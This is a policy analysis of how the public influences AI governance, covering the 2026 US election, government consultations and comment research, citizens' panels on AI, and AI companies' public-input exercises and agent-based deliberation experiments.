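FLI's statement after the election went further than its headline, with Kleinman writing that Americans had embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI and rebuked those who "took money from Silicon Valley". The results give this some support, since all six candidates whom Tomorrow Together opposed lost, as did all five general election targets of Guardrails Alliance. Republicans gave the same explanation for their losses. Spicer (2026), in *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026*, urged his party to recover by writing Trump's AI accord into law.

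But Democrats took both chambers of Congress and flipped more than 40 House seats, and nearly all of the two groups' targets were Republicans. Suppose the national swing alone gave each of Tomorrow Together's six targets a 70% chance of losing. If the races were independent, all six would lose about 12% of the time without any advertising. The true chance would be higher, because a national swing moves many races together.

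The two larger networks offer a better test, because each backed candidates from both parties. These are the results for the general election candidates whom Gage names, leaving out Leading the Future's safe seats:

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, for lighter rules | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First, for stronger safeguards | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

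All five Democrats backed by the two networks won, and seven of the eight Republicans lost. Five of Public First's nine candidates won, compared with one of Leading the Future's four, but Public First also backed a larger share of Democrats. In Florida's 25th district, where the networks backed opposing candidates, Leading the Future's Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer, although Public First had spent over three times as much. Thirteen candidates are too few to measure the effect of AI policy, but a candidate's party was a better guide to the result than which network backed them.

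The table also weakens Kleinman's claim about Silicon Valley. Anthropic is a San Francisco AI company, and Public First's Democrats won with the help of a network that Anthropic's people and money had built. Those Democrats included Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53. If voters were punishing candidates backed by technology money, they seem not to have done so when those candidates were Democrats. Guardrails Alliance did help defeat one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez in California, and the national swing can't explain that result. But it is a single race, and incumbents lose for many reasons.

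Residents voted against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, across 10 states. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) reports that voters in Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in the city charter. These measures were the clearest votes against the industry because people were voting on the industry itself instead of choosing between two parties. But such measures tend to reach the ballot in places where opponents are already organised, so the results don't mean that nearly every American town would vote the same way.

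Opposition to a data centre is also a poor guide to opinion on FLI's main demands. Someone may dislike the noise, lost farmland or higher electricity bills without having a view on whether outsiders should test AI models. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, a Republican who had welcomed data centres as lieutenant governor, later sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. AI sceptics still spent more against him than against anyone else, and he lost. But the cryptocurrency industry had put $64 million into the race, and his opponent was Sherrod Brown, a former senator whom Ohioans already knew well.

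Jobs and child safety raise a similar problem. A worker who expects software to replace her could vote for a "pro-human" candidate, but nothing in SB 53 would protect her job. A parent worried about chatbots could support either side of the preemption fight, since Trump's December order exempted child safety laws from the preemption it proposed. Kleinman's own list of grievances included AI companions for children, the replacement of workers and unwanted data centres, but not extinction.

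Independent analysts were more cautious than FLI. Hashim thinks the results make strong AI legislation much more likely, but he concluded that AI hadn't decided most people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. *AISN #85*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reported a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more cited corruption, the cost of living or the war with Iran (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Center also wants regulation, so it had no obvious reason to play down the issue. When Andrews described what South Carolinians wanted, she too named lower costs and an end to the war before data centres.

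The movement succeeded in that many of its preferred candidates took office, but the results don't show that they won because of AI. It is even harder to tell whether FLI's Protect What's Human advertisements helped, because Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races attacked technology companies or data centres in their own advertising.

The election could still change policy if politicians believe that AI decided it. White argues that much of Fairshake's power in Congress came from members' fear of its money, and that its losses have made it less frightening. The same may now be true of Leading the Future. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

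Hashim expects Congress to pass a law in early 2027 that is stronger than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thinks it could include compulsory testing, government approval for the most powerful models, and narrower preemption, which would leave more state laws in force. He made this forecast the morning after the election, when he thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats. Democrats would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most Senate bills require, and then Trump's signature.

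## What happens to comments sent to government consultations

Governments regularly ask for comments on policy, so campaigners can tell officials what they want without waiting for an election. Anyone from a freelance artist to Google can easily comment on an AI policy, but it is much harder to find out what officials did with the comment.

### Three governments ask about AI

Aaronson and Moreno studied three consultations held in 2023 and 2024. Australia asked for comments on a discussion paper about responsible AI, Colombia on a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically, and the US telecommunications agency on AI models with downloadable weights. Aaronson and Moreno examined how and when each government approached the public, what background material it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad range of people, who replied, and whether it showed any sign of using the replies.

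| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Replies | 510, of which 447 public | 73 | 326 |
| Individuals | 161 | 1 | 241 |
| Companies and business associations | 136 | 18 | 39 |
| Universities and research bodies | 66 | 42 | 25 |
| NGOs and charities | 65 | 3 | 17 |
| Government bodies | 5 | 8 | 0 |
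| Other | 14 | 1 | 4 |

The Australian breakdown covers only the public replies. Colombia's form made it hard to tell whether people were writing for themselves or for an employer, so the count of one "individual" there probably understates how many ordinary people replied.

The US agency asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia announced its consultation on social media five days before the deadline, and one respondent had trouble finding the draft. Australia made the most effort, with a virtual town hall and 11 roundtables that together drew 549 participants. An official inquiry into the Robodebt scandal published its report while the Australian consultation was open, which may have made Australians more willing to comment.

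Aaronson and Moreno criticise all three governments for hearing from less than 1% of their populations. This is an odd standard, since 1% of Americans would mean more than three million comments, and a few hundred can contain every important argument. Their criticism of what officials did with the comments is more serious. Alan Davidson, who ran the US agency, said in a speech that it had "listened to concerns", but he gave the speech six days before the consultation closed and didn't say what the concerns were. According to Aaronson and Moreno, the agency's final report didn't show how the comments had influenced it.

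Colombia is the clearest case of a government that largely kept its draft after consulting the public. It released the draft on 27 January, stopped taking comments on 6 February and published the final roadmap on 12 February. The ministry said that comments had improved the text, and later told the researchers by email that its technical team had analysed them carefully. But the final version kept the draft's structure and content, with no changes marked. The ministry had time to read the 73 replies in the six days after comments closed, but hardly enough to rethink a national policy. It had also consulted academics and industry before releasing the draft, so it had probably made the main choices already. A line-by-line comparison of the two versions could still reveal small changes.

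Australia did better. In January 2024 its government published an interim response that set out what people had said and what it would do about it. The government linked a new temporary expert group on AI safeguards to submissions asking for specialised oversight, and responded to suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno's final assessment puts Australia at the same level of participation as the other two, which seems harsh, even though a temporary advisory group is an easy concession and the government might have created one anyway.

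This kind of check is possible only when governments publish the comments. Aaronson and Moreno chose these three countries partly because their governments did so. Canada, for example, withholds comments for privacy reasons. Many people doubt that responding to consultations is worthwhile. In an OECD survey that Aaronson and Moreno cite, an average of only 32% of people across member countries thought their government was likely to adopt opinions expressed in a consultation.

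### A retreat in Britain and a revised report in California

The British government dropped its preferred option for AI and copyright after a consultation. In December 2024 it had proposed letting AI companies train models on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. It received more than 11,500 replies in ten weeks. By the government's own count, only 3% of the people who used the online survey backed that option, while 88% wanted companies to need a licence in every case.

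The replies probably didn't achieve this alone. Elton John, Paul McCartney and many other artists campaigned against the plan, newspapers protested on their front pages, and the House of Lords repeatedly voted to add protections for copyright owners to a data bill. The respondents were also self-selected, and many had income at stake. But such a lopsided count made it hard for ministers to present the opt-out as a fair compromise. Dropping a preference also falls well short of the licence requirement that the 88% had asked for.

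California offers a better view of how comments can change a text, although the writers were academics advising the governor, not officials. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in March 2025 and received more than 60 submissions, with academia, industry and civil society each sending at least a quarter. In the final version, published that June, they summarise the criticisms, say that they still disagree with many of them, and list the changes section by section.

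For example, many commenters had argued about using computing power to decide which models to regulate. Some wanted the report to keep this test and others wanted a firmer rejection. The final version criticises relying on the test alone more strongly than the draft did. It also adds a discussion of protection for whistleblowers who aren't employees. The report attributes the changes to feedback, further review and the pace of AI development, and it doesn't name the commenters, so no organisation can prove it was responsible for a particular change. But SB 53 largely followed the report's recommendations, so a useful comment on an academic draft had some chance of influencing a state law.

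### Who supplies the evidence

American agencies making binding rules must respond to significant comments, with only narrow exceptions, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). Courts long treated this duty as part of judging whether a rule was arbitrary. About a decade ago, the Supreme Court first described it as a procedural duty under the Administrative Procedure Act (Levin, 2025). But the public's right to participate in rulemaking does not include a right to influence it, according to Susan Webb Yackee's *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States* (2019).

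A comment that contains evidence is harder for an agency to dismiss. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined who provides this evidence. They collected 13,698 comments from 40 federal dockets (the public files on a proposed rule or a request for information) that dealt with AI and had led to some government response. They removed 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates and files without usable text. This left 2,664 comments, about a fifth of the total. The study therefore provides little evidence about members of the public who sent a paragraph or two.

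The researchers used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to extract citations from links, footnotes and reference lists. They checked the results against comments they had marked up by hand. About 82% of the citing sentences the model extracted were correct, and it found about 90% of those they had marked. Simple rules sorted most of the cited sources into research, law, government documents and websites. A second model, Claude Opus 5, looked up 2,714 sources that the rules couldn't sort. The researchers kept the 1,355 classifications it was most confident about, checked 623 of them and found 620 correct.

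Sorting the commenters was harder. In a test on 100 organisations, an automated tool gave 84% the right industry code, though an organisation with the wrong code could still end up in the right broad group.

The table compares each group's citations with those in business comments of the same length. A figure of 2 means twice as many. Brackets mark differences that could easily be due to chance.

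| Commenter | All citations | Research | Government documents | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | (1.6) | (1.2) |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | (2.8) |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | (1.1) | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Civil society, universities and government bodies all cited much more research than companies did. For citations of law, the gap with companies was reliable only for civil society and trade associations. Trade associations often represent these same companies, which can send a short letter and leave the legal argument to their association. Business as a whole was therefore better prepared than the figures for individual companies suggest.

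Tran and colleagues describe civil society groups as "honest brokers", who bring in varied evidence and keep a range of policies open. The evidence for this label is thin, because the researchers didn't record which policies the comments favoured, and an NGO could cite fifty papers that all support the ban it wants. They also found that more than half of the commenters they could check had cited their own organisation's work. 38 organisations accounted for 55% of these self-citations, and 13 of them were civil society groups, more than any other type. Citing your own investigation is reasonable when nobody else has done one, but officials may not treat it as independent support.

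The study's main limitation is that it measures what commenters supplied, not whether their comments changed a rule. Suppose a university cites twenty papers in favour of compulsory audits, a company objects in two pages without citing anything, and the agency drops the audits. The university would score far higher in this data even though the company got what it wanted. Many of the dockets haven't led to a regulation, so there were no outcomes to compare.

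### Who gets a rule changed

Research on other subjects does cover outcomes, and it's less encouraging for NGOs. In a 2006 paper, Yackee and Jason Webb Yackee analyzed more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business commenters influenced the final rules, and that business had more influence when it sent a larger share of the comments. Business sent over 57% of the comments and public interest groups sent 6%, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank.

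*Comments that Count* (2026), a newer study of company letters to the US financial regulator, found a similar pattern. The final rules were more likely to cite letters from listed companies and to change in the direction those companies wanted, especially when the companies defended management's interests.

If companies cite less but win more, citations can't be the whole explanation. Some companies have facts that no one else has, such as what compliance would cost. They also start earlier. Yackee reviews evidence that lobbyists influence rules before an agency publishes a draft, partly by keeping unwanted proposals from appearing at all, which a comment sent after publication can't do. In her own study of 36 transport rules, however, companies influenced some rules but did not dominate the process, and comments from state and local governments may have helped to balance theirs.

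The kind of change a commenter requests also affects whether an agency makes it. On rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised, according to the Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen*. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while requests to change the policy succeeded significantly less often. Agencies answered legal objections in the most detail but rarely changed the policy because of them.

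Organisations therefore shouldn't treat a detailed reply, or a mention in the final rule, as evidence that they influenced it. Tran and colleagues summarise a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules. In roughly two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they were rejecting, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court.

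### Form letters and detailed submissions

Many campaigns ask supporters to send the same letter. Tran and colleagues reproduce two such letters from the AI dockets, one from "an everyday American" who works as an artist in animation and the other from "an everyday American" who owns a small business. Both use nearly identical words to accuse OpenAI and Google of taking their work. The researchers removed such duplicates because they add no new information.

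*Lost in the Flood*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, tested whether officials treat form letters the same way. The researchers compared 1,049 mass campaigns on 22 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules from 2012 to 2016 with 417 comments from companies and organisations, which were usually more detailed. They recorded whether each rule became stricter or looser between draft and final version on up to five points, such as its deadlines and whom it covered. They then checked whether the changes matched what each comment had requested.

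| | Mass campaigns | Comments from organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the EPA mentioned in its response | 81% | 79% |
| Average number of mentions | 3 | 14 |
| Average share of points on which the rule matched the request | 26% | 42% |

The EPA acknowledged both kinds of comment equally often but discussed the organisations' comments at much greater length. The number of copies in a campaign had almost no correlation (0.01) with either mentions or matches. The average campaign had about 8,000 copies, and half had 285 or fewer.

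The gap in the last row is harder to interpret. Regulated companies sent most of the organisations' comments, while groups that wanted strict rules ran most of the campaigns. Once the researchers accounted for which side the sender was on, the remaining difference could have been due to chance, so the format may matter less than who is asking. The study also covers only one agency, under President Obama. Although his administration was sympathetic to environmentalists and their allies, their campaigns matched the final rules less often than industry's did (16% against 39%), perhaps because they asked for more than they expected to get.

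Well-known successes don't always show that comments changed a rule. The EPA received over a million comments on a 2015 water rule, about 90% of them from mass campaigns, and its administrator told the Senate that 87% were supportive. The final rule matched those comments, but they supported what the agency had already proposed. The Federal Communications Commission's rules on internet "fast lanes" are a better example. In 2014 the commission proposed letting internet providers sell faster access, then reversed itself after receiving a large number of objections. President Obama had publicly sided with the objectors, so the objections weren't the only pressure.

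Form letters may work mainly through politicians. In *Political Information in Bureaucratic Policymaking*, Devin Judge-Lord traced over 80% of 48 million comments on federal rules to campaigns by 100 organisations. He found that most of these organisations were public interest groups trying to widen a conflict, much as Schattschneider would have predicted. In the *Conclusion* to the same research, he argues that mass campaigns most likely influence agencies indirectly, by attracting members of Congress. Larger campaigns attracted more members, and coalitions with more members on their side won more often. This doesn't prove that the letters worked, because a prominent issue could produce both the letters and the politicians' interest.

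The benefits of a form letter to an organisation are therefore mostly political. It can show legislators and journalists that people care, and it may bring in members and donations, which Balla and colleagues suggest is sometimes the real purpose. A form letter is most useful when the dispute is about values and an elected politician can intervene. It gives the officials drafting a rule very little information they can use, and sending another 10,000 copies is unlikely to help.

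An organisation can use a detailed submission to propose a definition, correct a mistake or provide evidence that officials don't have. In binding US rulemaking, the submission can also support a later court case. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes organised groups "packing the record" with material for future lawsuits. When officials are only gathering advice, a submission has to be useful enough that they choose to adopt it. Writing a detailed submission also takes expert staff time, which a small NGO might spend better on a meeting before the draft appears.

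An organisation with the resources to organise template letters and write its own submission should probably send them to different people. In Scotland, Amnesty intended its members' template letters for politicians, who could respond to the number of letters, and sent its own submission to the police.

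## Citizens' panels and assemblies on AI

Organisers of a citizens' panel want to hear from people who rarely answer government consultations, so they choose members by lot, often pay them to attend and give them several days to learn about the subject. Supporters say the resulting advice is better informed than an opinion poll and more legitimate than lobbying. Critics say the sponsor chooses the question and can ignore the panel's advice, so a panel may just be an expensive form of participation washing. Recent panels on AI provide some evidence for both views.

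### From the letter to the vote

Organisers begin by writing to thousands of randomly chosen people. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual number of invitations at 10,000 to 30,000, for a panel of about 30 to 200 members. The Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU (2024) reports in *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence within the EU* that Belgium's foreign ministry sent 16,200 letters for a panel on AI that year. The ministry addressed half of the letters to less well-off people, because they volunteer less often.

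A second draw then picks the members from the volunteers. It isn't a simple lottery, because volunteers differ from the population. Take an invented case in which 200 people volunteer, 120 of them graduates, for a panel of 40. If graduates make up 40% of the population, the organisers need 16 graduates and 24 others:

- chance for a graduate: 16 ÷ 120 = 13%
- chance for a non-graduate: 24 ÷ 80 = 30%

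Organisers who set quotas for age, sex, region and education all at once need software to select members. Kyi and colleagues describe an algorithm, used for at least 40 assemblies, designed to fill the quotas while treating volunteers as equally as possible.

The members must then be able to attend. Belgium paid each of them €320, arranged childcare, provided interpreters, and supplied hotel rooms for those who lived far from Brussels. All 60 turned up and only three dropped out.

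The learning stage comes next. The Belgian members watched demonstrations of 15 AI applications, wrote down their questions and put them to experts the next day. After that, members usually alternate between sessions of the whole panel and small groups with a facilitator who is supposed to stay neutral.

Finally, assemblies have to turn days of conversation into a short text. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) explains how members did this in French-speaking Switzerland. They voted on the issues they had raised, and the groups then narrowed these from eight clusters to five. Members set objectives and drafted proposals for each issue, and voted to settle disputes over them. Editors changed the wording on a large screen while everybody watched.

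Liverpool's organisers used a quicker method that fewer people could follow. Residents wrote about 80 principles for the use of data and AI. The chair grouped and merged these into 22, partly over lunch, and residents then ranked them individually. According to *Residents' Assembly on Data and AI Innovation Evaluation* (Beckett and Fryer-Smith, 2025), some residents didn't understand how the list had shrunk, and one table was frustrated at losing a set of principles it had worded carefully. Whoever merges the drafts has a lot of power over the result, even with good intentions.

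### Four panels

| | United Kingdom | Belgium | Liverpool City Region | French-speaking Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Autumn 2023 | February to April 2024 | March 2025 | November 2025 |
| Members | 11 | 60 | 59 | 40 |
| Length | One week | Six days | Four days | Four days |
| Organiser | Connected by Data, an NGO | Belgian foreign ministry | Civic Data Cooperative, a local data project | EPFL AI Center, with the University of Geneva |
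| Result | 7 recommendations | 9 key messages | Charter of 11 principles | 19 proposals |
| Response | No government had promised one | Officials took questions at a public event | Three public bodies signed up to the charter | No authority had commissioned the advice |

Britain's People's Panel on AI attended public events held alongside the government's AI Safety Summit. Its recommendations included a global body to govern AI and a continuing national conversation about AI. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technology university in Lausanne, puts the number of Swiss proposals at 20, but the final text contains 19.

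Costs are harder to compare. Beckett and Fryer-Smith give only the postage for Liverpool, about £10,700 for letters and £2,700 for reminder postcards. That is £227 for each resident who took part, before any spending on staff, venue, meals or payments. A charity could write many consultation replies for the cost of one panel.

Panels chosen by lot are also less representative than they seem, because few of the people invited volunteer. In Belgium 7% did, and in Liverpool and Switzerland about 2.5%. Quotas can correct for age or education, but they can't easily correct for willingness to give up several days to talk about AI. In Liverpool only five people who had never heard of AI replied, and four of them later declined. In Switzerland, people on the political right were less likely to volunteer, though the final draw made up part of the difference. These groups were still far more varied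 than the people who normally comment on AI policy.

### Better informed, and friendlier to AI

Members said they had learned a lot. Of the 52 Liverpool residents who answered the survey, 35 rated their knowledge of AI before the assembly as low or very low, and none did so afterwards. But when the evaluators later asked residents to explain what AI was, only about seven of 31 gave a reasonable definition, and several others mainly described its benefits. Members' confidence in their knowledge is therefore a poor measure of how well they understood AI. The charter can still be useful, because people can judge whether a welfare agency should explain its decisions without knowing how machine learning works.

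Members also came to like AI more in all three of the panels whose organisers or evaluators measured it.

| Panel | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Trust in AI, out of 5 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Belgium | Worry about AI's development, out of 5 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Belgium | AI as a threat to employment, out of 5 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Liverpool | Residents rating AI's effect on society at 8 or more out of 10 | 10 of 36 | 28 of 45 |

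The Liverpool figures leave out people who answered "don't know". In Switzerland, the 39 members who filled in an exit survey reported a more favourable view of AI on average, a statistically significant shift.

One explanation is that residents learned more about AI, and people who had heard mostly about killer robots may have been relieved to see software that helps doctors. Another is that the speakers were promoting AI. Liverpool's first day was largely presentations by the NHS, the regional authority and the university, which were all expected to sign the charter. "Almost like trying to convince us that its' good for us," one resident told the evaluators. The organisers had planned to cover risks on the second day, but residents at only half the tables discussed them in any depth. The organisers added a session on harms on the third day, by which time many residents had made up their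 minds. At least one facilitator also encouraged the residents at a table to be positive.

Most residents didn't feel manipulated, and 50 of 52 agreed that the information was fair and balanced. But someone who knows little about AI will find it hard to notice what a speaker has left out. Kyi and colleagues cite research in which elites could not easily manipulate panels through framing. The Liverpool evidence is a reason to be less sure that this holds when the subject is new to most members.

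None of these panels had a control group, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the panel. The Swiss and Liverpool organisers could have tested this fairly cheaply by sending the same two questionnaires to the volunteers they didn't select, of whom there were 137 in the Swiss case and more than 450 in Liverpool. The answers would have shown how far opinions moved among similar people who didn't take part.

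Members with friendlier views of AI still didn't ask for weaker rules. The Belgians wanted human involvement throughout important decisions, limits on the power of a few AI companies, and global agreements on AI. They suggested that willing countries start without the others, as some had done to ban landmines. Their fear for jobs had nearly halved, but they still warned in their report that AI might raise unemployment and drain social security. The Swiss members proposed an independent audit body and a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses.

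### Who chooses the question

Critics are right that sponsors set the limits of debate. The Liverpool assembly was asked to describe "trustworthy and beneficial data and AI innovation", which assumes that such innovation should happen. Residents could still draw red lines, and stakeholders had worried beforehand that the charter would be too cautious. A question such as "should the NHS use AI to sort patients?" would have given residents more room to say no.

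Belgium's organisers let the members choose the themes and had guest speakers respond to what members had raised. But they also encouraged the panel to discuss how AI might develop instead of recommending what the EU should do, because they feared that technical recommendations would quickly become outdated. The resulting messages were vague. A trade union and a software company could both accept that "AI must help people without replacing them", and this may be part of the reason why nearly every member approved every message. Kyi and colleagues report that, in one study of earlier panels, three-quarters of proposed policies had more than 90% support. Such figures can reflect real persuasion, but people also find it easier to agree on a general value than to decide who should pay for a policy.

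In Switzerland, the sponsor's influence is easier to suspect because the sponsor stood to gain. Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center introduced the subject on the first day and spoke again on the second. The members later asked policymakers for lasting funding for AI research and named EPFL as an example of an institution that should receive it. They might well have done so anyway. In a survey of 734 residents before the assembly, 57% reported high trust in universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, against 10% for technology companies. Members also gave EPFL 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. Still, the organisers could have avoided the doubt by asking someone with no stake in research budgets to give the first lecture.

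### What happened to the advice

The Belgian panel reported too late to affect the AI Act. EU governments gave the Act their final approval on 21 May 2024, four days before the members presented their report. According to the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU's *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, there was still some distance between citizens' concerns and the Act. For example, the members wanted deepfakes in the high-risk category and were surprised to learn that the Act treated them as low risk. The panel's work was still useful because its task was to look at the next five years, but the EU had just made the decision on which its advice was most specific. The EU banned nudification apps in 2026, but the scandal over Grok was a much more likely cause than the panel's two-year-old report.

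FPS Foreign Affairs, the Belgian foreign ministry, wrote that the panel's vision would "inspire the European Commission and the Belgian government", which is hard to hold anyone to. A minister, members of the European Parliament and industry representatives came to a three-hour launch, where panel members asked what would happen next. Davies, who observed the panel and works for Connected by Data, writes in *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI* that it was still unclear at the end how the panel would have influence. Davies thinks panels need continued advocacy afterwards to have an impact.

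Few journalists paid attention. The Belgian organisers invited the press every weekend, but hardly anyone came, and the members complained about this in their report. Davies also saw few reporters at the launch, and adds that the British panel didn't get the mainstream coverage its organisers had aimed for. The lack of coverage weakens the claim to legitimacy more than the small number of members does, because sixty people can't lend much authority to a policy if the other 11 million Belgians have never heard of them. Word of mouth helps a little. Liverpool's residents estimated they had told at least 799 people about the charter, but the staff were too busy to post about the assembly on social media while it was running.

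Liverpool got the clearest response. NHS Cheshire and Merseyside, the regional authority and a university health research group all signed letters promising to embed the principles in their work. The regional authority said it would start by adding the principles to the rules it was writing for handling information. The organisers had involved all three from the start, which probably explains their willingness better than the quality of the charter does. The drawback was that the future signatories were also the main speakers on the first day.

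Nobody enforces the charter. The signatories are supposed to hold themselves and one another to account. Funding for the Civic Data Cooperative was due to end in December 2025. Beckett and Fryer-Smith already saw signs that some organisations might follow only the principles they liked. They recommended another evaluation after 12 to 18 months, because theirs could record only promises. They were independent of the organisers but wrote their evaluation for them. They also gave advice during the assembly, such as moving residents to new tables, so they were partly judging their own suggestions.

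The British panel had a more visible influence on research than on government. The research project Public Voices in AI later worked with the panel's members and presented the panel as an example of meaningful public inclusion.

### Did a panel lead to a law?

Taiwan is the best candidate in AI policy. In March 2024 its digital ministry brought together about 450 people online to discuss fraudulent advertising, as criminals had been using deepfakes of celebrities to promote fake investments. The participants were chosen from volunteers who had answered text messages sent to random numbers. They favoured making platforms take more responsibility for the advertisements they carry.

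That July the legislature passed a law against fraud. Wang reports on the news site Focus Taiwan that platforms must stop hosting advertisements that they know are fraudulent or that someone has reported as fraudulent, and can be fined up to NT$100 million (about US$3 million). The law fits what the participants wanted, and it passed only four months after the panel. But fraud was already a major political issue, and the ministry was probably already considering legislation on platform liability when it asked the public about it. The case that the panel influenced the law would be much stronger if drafts of the bill from before and after March differed on the points the participants had discussed.

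Ireland offers firmer evidence, though on subjects other than AI. Its assemblies recommended allowing same-sex marriage and abortion, the government put both to referendums, and voters approved them in 2015 and 2018. Kyi and colleagues describe the procedure that helps there, in which a parliamentary committee reviews an assembly's recommendations and reports to the government. The government may set a timetable and has to give reasons for rejecting any recommendation, so it can't easily ignore them. None of the four AI panels in the table had a comparable procedure for handling its advice.

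### Forums run by AI companies

AI companies can act on public advice without waiting for a parliament, but nobody can force them to. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a "constitution", Anthropic's term for a list of principles used to train a model. In the experiment, called Collective Constitutional AI, participants proposed rules on an online platform and voted on one another's suggestions. The researchers turned the rules with broad support into principles. About half of the content overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution, but the public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for disabled people more.

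The researchers then trained two small models, one on each constitution. The model trained on the public's version showed less social bias than the other and did about as well on tests of language and mathematics. This is better evidence of influence than any government panel has produced, because the other model shows what would have happened without the public's advice.

However, the participants influenced only an experimental model, which Anthropic didn't release as a product, and Anthropic's staff decided how to word the principles and which suggestions to leave out. Participants voted but had no discussion beyond that and no experts to question. Anthropic later added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution that its staff had written, with comments from outside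 experts.

OpenAI gave ten outside teams $100,000 each in 2023 to test democratic ways of setting rules for AI. In 2025 it asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others as they were.

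Meta came closest to a real panel. In October 2023, it worked with Stanford University to bring together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots in small groups, with briefing material and experts. Most thought chatbots should be allowed to behave like humans as long as users knew what they were talking to. That answer suited Meta, which was building such chatbots, but participants may have sincerely held that view.

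The Anthropic and OpenAI exercises, which Kyi and colleagues treat as precedents for using panels in technology policy, are precedents only for consultation. In each case the company chose the subject and decided which answers to use. Participants could not have ordered the company to stop building the model, and they had no parliament or court to turn to if it ignored them.

### Standing assemblies

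A panel that meets once can't check what officials did with its advice. Paris, Brussels and Copenhagen have made citizens' panels a permanent part of city government, and some members of AI panels want something similar. The Swiss assembly listed further citizens' assemblies among the ways to guide and assess a national AI strategy. The Belgian panel asked for follow-up and suggested a European working group to monitor the AI Act.

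Kyi and colleagues go further and would let a panel decide whether people's data can be used. Their "consent assemblies" would replace the pop-ups that ask each internet user to accept data collection, which few people read. A company or regulator would submit a request, for example to train generative AI on people's posts. An existing body such as a data protection authority could convene the assembly. Members chosen by lot would hear from companies, lawyers and NGOs, and could agree, refuse or set conditions. Each assembly would rule on a purpose for using data, because holding one for every company would be unworkable.

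This would give members much more power than the four AI panels had, and it addresses the problem that no individual can negotiate with an AI company over one photograph. The obvious objection is that 60 strangers would be consenting for someone who would have refused. Kyi and colleagues suggest that vulnerable groups could make separate decisions, but a person who disagreed with her group would still be bound by its decision. EU law also treats consent as a person's own agreement, so legislators would have to change the law.

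The proposal is a design exercise based on two invented scenarios, which an outside expert on panels reviewed. It cites a study in which people agreed on shared privacy settings in 97.5% of cases, after little more than three minutes on average. Agreeing about a smart device is much easier than agreeing whether OpenAI may train on a nation's photographs, so the figure is weak evidence of how an assembly would go. A pilot on one narrow purpose, with a regulator that had promised to follow the result, would provide much stronger evidence.

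### AI agents as stand-ins

Belgium's organisers tried using AI to transcribe and summarise some discussions. The summaries mostly matched the facilitators' notes, though recordings from laptops were sometimes too poor to use. The Swiss members were proud of deliberating without any AI.

Researchers at Google DeepMind have tested a much bigger change, in which an AI agent interviews a person and then takes her place in the discussion. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) argue that agents could represent people in far more debates than they have time for, and could discuss confidential information that a company or government won't show to the public. But a person couldn't fully check what her agent had done with information she wasn't allowed to see.

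In the main experiment, 746 Americans each tried three ways of dividing an AI safety budget among four priorities. They rated their satisfaction at 7.6 out of 10 when they joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other people, 6.9 when an AI agent interviewed them and argued on their behalf, and 6.1 when a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

The paper's headline figure is that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and taking part in person, but this figure depends on the measure. The table gives each method's advantage over the single system, in standard deviations.

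| Measure | Represented by an agent | Taking part in person | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | About 40% |
| Direct comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | About 58% |
| Satisfaction questionnaire | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.25 | 0.30 | 82% |

The agents do reasonably well on all four, but every figure describes how people felt. The experiment didn't test whether the budgets were wiser, and no participant deliberated with another person, so it can't show how agents compare with a citizens' panel. People who took part themselves also changed their own budgets more, by 15.4 percentage points against 13.9, so people who send an agent may learn a little less.

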